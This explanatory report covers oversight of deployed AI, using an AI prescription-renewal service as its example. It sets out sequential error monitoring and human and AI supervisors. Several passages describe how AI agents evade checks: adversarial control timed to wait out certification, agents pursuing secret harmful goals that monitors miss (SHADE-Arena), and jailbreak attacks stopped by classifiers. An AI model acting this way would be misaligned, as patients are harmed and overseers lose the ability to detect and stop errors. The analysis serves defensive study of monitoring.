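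The office plans to track refill times, adherence, safety, workload and cost, but it has postponed most measures of benefit to later phases, when doctors will be checking less. It would learn more by following patients, including those the system refused or referred, through pharmacy and hospital records from the start. The useful outcomes to track would be gaps in treatment, emergency visits, hospital admissions and abnormal laboratory results within a few months, reported separately for each drug. Independent doctors should also review a random sample of approvals and referrals without seeing what the AI or the first doctor decided.

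An especially easy test would use the patients who agree to share their medical records. Doctronic could run each of their requests twice, once with the record and once with only the pharmacy data and the patient's answers, and count how often the record changes the decision. If it changes one decision in 1,000, the state's choice not to require records looks reasonable. If it changes one in 20, many of the renewals that Doctronic's doctors approved may have been mistakes the doctors had no way to detect.

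## Evidence on monitoring during deployment

In Utah's trial, doctors check fewer renewals with each stage, so another check must find the faults they would have caught. In-deployment monitoring means checking a system's work while it is in use, with the power to correct, restrict or stop it. Its value depends heavily on how soon someone learns of an error, which can take from a few seconds to most of a year.

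### The monitoring loop

Monitoring is a loop of observing the work, comparing it with a reference, deciding whether the difference matters, and intervening if it does. At the renewal clinic, a program might record whether the system opened the kidney result and compare that with the protocol for the drug. If the system skipped the result, the program would hold the prescription until a doctor had looked at it. Any step can fail. At Peach Bottom, supervisors could see that operators were asleep but didn't intervene.

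The clinic can check individual steps, finished cases or patients' outcomes:

| Check | Example | When it finds an error |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | A program confirms that the system opened the kidney result | Within seconds, before the prescription leaves |
| A sample of finished cases | A doctor rereads 5% of each day's renewals | Within a day or so if the case is in the sample; otherwise never |
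| Outcomes | The clinic counts hospital admissions over the next month | Weeks to months later, if anyone connects the admission with the renewal |

Step checks are the fastest, but they find only the mistakes that somebody wrote a rule for. A program can easily confirm that the system opened a file, but not that it took the contents into account.

In *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) propose a broader check. It first flags inputs unlike the data the system learned from, such as a new type of laboratory report. A good system may still handle an unfamiliar input well, so the framework then shows a human operator how the system is dealing with it. The operator decides whether to switch to a fallback, which at the clinic would be a doctor. This seems sensible, but the design has no measured results. It also depends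 on an operator who can interpret what the system is doing, and flagging every slight change in the inputs would produce many false alarms.

### Finding a rise in errors from a sample

Suppose a service handles 1,000 renewals a day and doctors review a random 5% of them. A faulty update then raises the error rate from 1% to 3%. The reviewers, who see 50 cases a day, now find an average of 1.5 errors a day instead of 0.5. A day with two errors is only weak evidence that the error rate has risen, because even at the old rate they would find at least two on about one day in eleven.

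A sequential test solves this by accumulating evidence from day to day. It keeps a running likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the error rate is 3%, divided by their probability if it is still 1%. The ratio starts at 1. Each error multiplies it by 3 (3% divided by 1%), and each correct case multiplies it by about 0.98 (97% divided by 99%). The clinic raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 100. If the error rate stays at 1%, the chance that the ratio reaches 100 is at most one in 100, however long the clinic keeps monitoring.

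If the error rate is 3%, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132

per reviewed case. Since ln 100 is about 4.6, the alarm takes roughly 350 reviewed cases, or a week. The system makes about 140 extra errors in that week, and the reviewers see only about seven of them.

| Share reviewed | Cases reviewed a day | Time to alarm | Extra errors by then |
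|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 35 days | 700 |
| 5% | 50 | 7 days | 140 |
| 10% | 100 | 3.5 days | 70 |
| 20% | 200 | Under 2 days | 35 |
| 100% | 1,000 | About 8 hours | 7 |

The number of extra errors made before the alarm depends on the share of renewals reviewed but not on how busy the service is. The clinic with 20,000 renewals a year would also make about 140 extra errors before the alarm if it reviewed 5% of them, but the alarm would take four months. Small clinics that use the same version of a system therefore have a good reason to pool their reviews.

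A clinic can also change the share it reviews as evidence builds up. If it reviews 5% until the ratio reaches 10 and then 20% until it reaches 100, the alarm comes after fewer than 90 extra errors instead of 140. The chance of ever increasing reviews unnecessarily is at most one in ten, and doing so would take a few extra hours of a doctor's time.

The basic test has a serious flaw, because a long period of good work makes the ratio so small that a later rise in errors takes much longer to detect. After 100 days at a 1% error rate, the ratio would be around 10⁻²⁰, and the service would then need about 77 days to notice a rise to 3%. The statistician E. S. Page published the usual remedy in 1954, which amounts to never letting the ratio fall below 1. The alarm then takes about a week again, however long the system worked well before. But the guarantee about false alarms no longer holds, and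 the service would have a false alarm about once a year.

Choosing which cases to review can help more than reviewing more of them. Hard cases make up 2% of the clinic's queue, so a service with the same mix would have 20 a day. If an update makes the system fail all 20, the overall error rate rises from 1% to about 3%, as in the example. A random daily sample of 50 would include only one of these cases on average. If the doctors reviewed all 20 hard cases and 30 of the others, they would find 20 errors on the first day with the same amount of work. But this works only if the clinic has already guessed which cases are hard and can pick them out.

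Tracking outcomes is much slower. Suppose one wrong renewal in 50 puts the patient in hospital within a month. The 20 extra errors a day then cause 0.4 extra admissions. If five of each day's patients would go to hospital within a month anyway, the same kind of test needs about 295 days of admissions data to distinguish 5.4 admissions a day from 5. By then, including the month's wait for outcomes, the system would have made about 6,500 extra errors. Outcomes are still worth tracking because they can reveal harm that no reviewer thought to look for.

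### What a better admission test cannot do

Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a stricter test before deployment cannot replace monitoring in the worst case, where an adversary can interfere with the system but waits until the system is certified. The proof assumes that the adversary can tell when certification happens, that nobody can revoke the certificate, and that nobody checks the system's work afterwards.

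Suppose an untouched system gets its certificate at trial S₀, and the adversary can then make each trial fail with probability v. Over n trials in total, the adversary can cause an expected number of failures after certification of at least

v × E[(n − S₀)₊]

where E is the average and the plus sign means that the bracket counts as zero if the system isn't certified before trial n. The argument is short. Until certification, the compromised system behaves exactly like the untouched one, so it gets its certificate at the same moment. From then on, every trial adds v to the expected count.

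A second result compares this with an untouched system, which fails with probability p. If the certifier passes untouched systems at least a share 1 − γ of the time, and the certificate allows H further trials without inspection, the expected number of extra failures is at least

H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

Suppose a certifier passes 95% of good renewal systems, the certified system handles 20,000 renewals in a year, and an adversary raises its error rate from 1% to 3%. The formula then gives 20,000 × 0.02 × 0.95, or 380 extra errors. This number doesn't depend on how clever or how long the test is. A stricter test can reduce it only by also rejecting more good systems, and can require many more trials. In one of Singh's settings, with a reference failure rate of 45%, ruling out a rate one percentage point higher would take about 22,900 trials instead of the 40 planned, and the extra failures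 after certification would be the same.

Most renewal systems presumably have no such adversary, so 380 is a worst case, not a forecast. But the same arithmetic applies to an ordinary accident. If the developer installs a faulty update the day after certification, the test could not have detected it either, and the extra errors continue until someone notices them. The adversary waits for the certificate, but an accidental fault may already exist during testing, so a longer test has some chance of exposing it.

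### Revoking the certificate

Singh also designs a monitor that can permanently revoke a certificate. The test in the previous example is designed to detect a rise in the error rate to 3%, so it can miss smaller rises. Below an error rate of about 1.8%, the ratio tends to fall because correct cases reduce it faster than errors increase it. At 1.7%, the service could therefore make seven extra errors a day for a long time without an alarm.

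The new monitor averages the likelihood ratios for many possible rates, from just above the reference to nearly 100%. It needs about 660 cases instead of 350 to detect a rate of 3%, the rise that the simpler test was designed for, but it doesn't have the same blind spot. Its guarantee holds even against an adversary who knows the rule and can see the current ratio. The number of failures beyond those expected at the reference rate can grow only roughly with the square root of the number of trials, instead of in proportion to it.

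For 20,000 renewals with a reference rate of 1% and a 1% false-alarm limit, the formula allows about 630 errors above the reference. This is a strong guarantee against an adversary who makes half of all renewals fail, which would otherwise cause 9,800 extra errors. It doesn't help against an adversary who raises the error rate to 3%, because that would cause only about 400 extra errors in a year even without monitoring. In practice, the monitor would usually catch such a rise after about 13 extra errors, provided somebody judged every case.

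Singh tested the monitor on an AI agent doing simulated banking tasks, in 48 matched runs of 24 tasks each. An adversarial controller had information about how close the monitor was to raising an alarm.

| Average per run | No monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Security violations | 12.00 | 3.81 |
| Tasks completed or attempted | 24.00 | 12.21 |
| Violations per task | 50% | 31% |

The monitor revoked 45 of the 48 runs, and violations fell by 68%. But about 70% of that reduction came from stopping the work, since 12.21 tasks at the original rate would have produced about six violations. The rest came from a lower violation rate while the agent was still working. A simpler monitor that looked for one particular rate allowed 4.71 violations per run.

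The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 further runs without interference, although by the rule of three the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6% per run. The experiment was a simulation by a single researcher, who hasn't released the code or the individual records. A program could also check after each task whether a violation had occurred, an advantage that the clinic lacks.

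A bank might readily halt half its tasks to prevent most of the violations, but a clinic that stops its renewal system after 12 of the day's 24 requests still has 12 patients who need their medicine. The value of a monitor therefore depends on having someone to take over. A less drastic response, such as restricting the system to statins or going back to last month's version, would keep more of the system's benefit, but Singh's guarantee covers only a permanent stop.

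### Human supervisors

Most licensing proposals rely on a person to notice errors and overrule the system. Automation complacency is the tendency to check a machine's work less carefully because it is usually right. Mackworth's observers missed more signals as their watch went on, even without a machine to rely on. AI advice can make the problem worse by reducing how much people check and by changing what they conclude when they do.

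The engineers Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods studied how AI affects judgement with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant rated how concerned they were about the patient in ten past intensive-care cases. They worked without AI, with the AI's prediction of an emergency, with its notes on the relevant data, or with both. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that, compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when its predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

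These percentages measure how well people's ratings separated emergencies from other cases. A fall of 100% means the ratings no longer separated them at all, and a larger fall means people were more worried about non-emergencies than emergencies. Some of the misleading predictions were for cases that nurses without AI found easy. The notes made little difference, even when they pointed to data that contradicted the prediction. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) explains that the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which overwhelmed everything else on the screen.

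These results don't show that the AI does harm overall, because misleading advice may be rare. If its advice were always at one extreme or the other, people would do better on average as long as it was right about two-thirds of the time. But a supervisor is there to catch the rare cases where the AI is wrong. The researchers don't think laziness explains the result. Participants apparently couldn't tell when the prediction was wrong, so telling them to concentrate might not help. Most participants were students, and they judged patients with AI advice instead of approving decisions the AI had already made.

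The evidence on effort comes from a 2022 working paper. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to pick candidates with good mathematical ability from 44 job applications each. The candidates' real test scores were known to the researcher, so he could mark every decision. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was:

| AI's accuracy | Followed the AI | Time per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
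|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Perfect | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the worse AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a large and statistically clear difference. The better AI didn't make recruiters much quicker than having no AI, so the difference seems to come from the worse AI making them more careful.

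The data don't support the confidence of HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, which calls it "clear and striking" that recruiters with the worse AI also made better decisions. The difference in correct decisions was one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which also counted how confident recruiters were, the difference was borderline statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, expects the difference in accuracy not to replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

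Collins also reports that the better AI was right 85% of the time on its own, but recruiters who used it were right only 74% of the time. They rejected even a perfect AI's advice in about one case in seven. A supervisor who can overrule the system may therefore add more errors than they remove, which is awkward for licensing proposals. Suppose the renewal system gets ten of 1,000 requests wrong, and a doctor catches six of those errors but wrongly reverses 1% of the 990 correct decisions. The clinic ends up with about 14 wrong decisions instead of ten, although wrongly refusing a renewal may do less harm than approving a dangerous one.

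One response is to separate detecting errors from correcting them. A doctor's objection could prompt another doctor to review the decision instead of automatically reversing it. The clinic should also add renewals it knows are wrong to the review queue and measure how many its doctors catch. If a doctor catches 12 out of 20, a review that finds no errors is fairly weak evidence that there are none, though with only 20 cases the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Telling doctors afterwards which errors they missed might help keep them alert, as feedback did for Mackworth's observers. The clinic would have to make sure that no planted prescription reached a pharmacy.

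Supervisors may also lose the skill they need. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, argues that people stay competent by doing the work themselves, which they stop doing once AI takes it over. It recommends regular practice without AI, much as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. The argument is plausible, and the practice would add little work for the clinic. A doctor could handle a few dozen requests a month alone, before seeing the system's answer, and the clinic could use the same cases to check the system.

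Evidence from real wards and clinics is scarce. The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found 13 reports of AI systems that met its definition of an agent. Only two evaluated nurses working with such a system in live care, and none tested how patients get redress after an AI error.

### AI monitors

A second AI model could read every renewal, which no clinic can afford to have doctors do. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI in their own work. How well the overseeing model detects mistakes depends greatly on the kind of mistake.

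In *SHADE-Arena* (2025), Kutasov and colleagues gave AI agents complicated tasks, some of which came with a secret harmful goal, and asked other models to identify the harmful runs. The best monitor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an area under the curve of 0.87, where guessing would give 0.5. A monitor that reads thousands of cases has to keep false alarms rare, which limits how many harmful runs it can catch. If the monitor's suspicion scores for harmless and harmful runs follow bell curves of equal width, an area of 0.87 means it catches about 48% of harmful runs at a 5% false-alarm rate, and only about 23% at a 1% rate.

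Monitors do better at narrower tasks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that block attempts to get information about dangerous weapons from a model. The filters cut the success rate of a set of artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. Judging whether a renewal is clinically right seems closer to the harder task, since the monitor has to understand a long record. The models in both studies are now old. Newer monitors are probably better, but the systems they would have to check probably are too.

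Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong prescription renewals and wrongly flags 2% of correct ones. With ten errors in 1,000 renewals, it flags nine wrong ones and about 20 correct ones. If the system improves so that only one renewal in 1,000 is wrong, the monitor still flags about 20 correct ones, but at most one wrong one. The doctor who handles the flags may then start to dismiss them.

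A monitor may also share the weaknesses of the system it checks. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If wrong answers to a four-option question were random, they would match a third of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers, so buying the monitor from another company is a weaker safeguard than it appears.

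For this reason, a certifier should test the monitor on mistakes the renewal system has actually made. A monitor might catch 90 out of 100 errors that an examiner invented, such as a dose ten times too high, but only 30 out of 100 of the system's own, because the same confusing letters mislead both models. A test using only invented errors would then greatly overstate how well the monitor works. Collecting 100 real mistakes takes time, since at a 1% error rate doctors would have to review about 10,000 cases.

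### Monitoring independent of the agent

Runtime assurance is the engineering term for keeping a system within safe limits while it runs. It works best when the monitor is independent of the system, or agent, that it checks. Using a different model as the monitor provides only part of that independence, and the monitor's source of evidence may matter more. If the renewal system summarizes a patient's record and leaves out a kidney result, neither a highly capable model nor a doctor could find that result from the summary alone, but a weaker monitor that reads the original letters might.

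The monitor's record of what happened should also come from outside the agent. The software that stores the files can log which pages the agent opened, and the agent shouldn't be able to change that log. The power to stop the work also has to be separate from the agent. A program at the pharmacy connection can hold prescriptions even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop.

Monitoring needs independent organisations as well as independent software. A developer that earns money from every renewal has a reason to set a high threshold for alarms. California's regulator depended on Cruise for evidence, while the Austin school district had its own cameras. A state that licenses AI systems could give an outside reviewer direct access to a random sample of records. This would cost money and let more people see patients' files, but a 5% sample would expose far fewer files than a full audit.

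### When monitoring comes too late

Monitoring after the fact doesn't undo harm. If a patient takes a dangerous combination of drugs on Monday, a review on Tuesday can only protect the next patient. The same is true when an agent deletes a database or sends money abroad. Singh's guarantee limits the number of failures before the system stops, but it always allows some, and it treats minor and fatal failures equally.

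Irreversible actions have to be checked before they are taken. The clinic could hold every blood-thinner renewal for a day so that a doctor can review it, but send statin renewals straight to the pharmacy. A one-day delay rarely matters if patients ask before they run out. For urgent treatment, where waiting is dangerous, the clinic may have to avoid using the system at all.

Delayed outcomes cause a different problem. A patient whose blood-pressure treatment is slightly wrong may have a stroke five years later. If the developer replaces the model every month, that stroke is evidence about a version the clinic stopped using long ago. The clinic can track an earlier sign, such as blood pressure, but then it has to assume that the sign predicts the later outcome. That link is well established for blood pressure but much less so for many other measurements.

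Sometimes nobody can tell whether a deployed system was right. Flehmig and colleagues note that systems in use, unlike those in a test, have no correct answers to be checked against. A doctor's review is the usual substitute, but in Utah the second doctor overruled about two-thirds of the first doctor's objections.

Disagreement like this makes monitoring much slower to detect a rise in errors. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of real errors and wrongly mark 2% of correct renewals as errors. When the true error rate rises from 1% to 3%, the rate they report rises only from 2.8% to 4.3%. With 50 reviews a day, a sequential test designed for those two rates would take about 24 days to raise an alarm instead of seven, and the system would have made nearly 480 extra errors by then instead of 140. Having two doctors review each case and settle their differences would shorten the delay but double the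 cost per case, so the clinic would first need to find out how often its doctors disagree.
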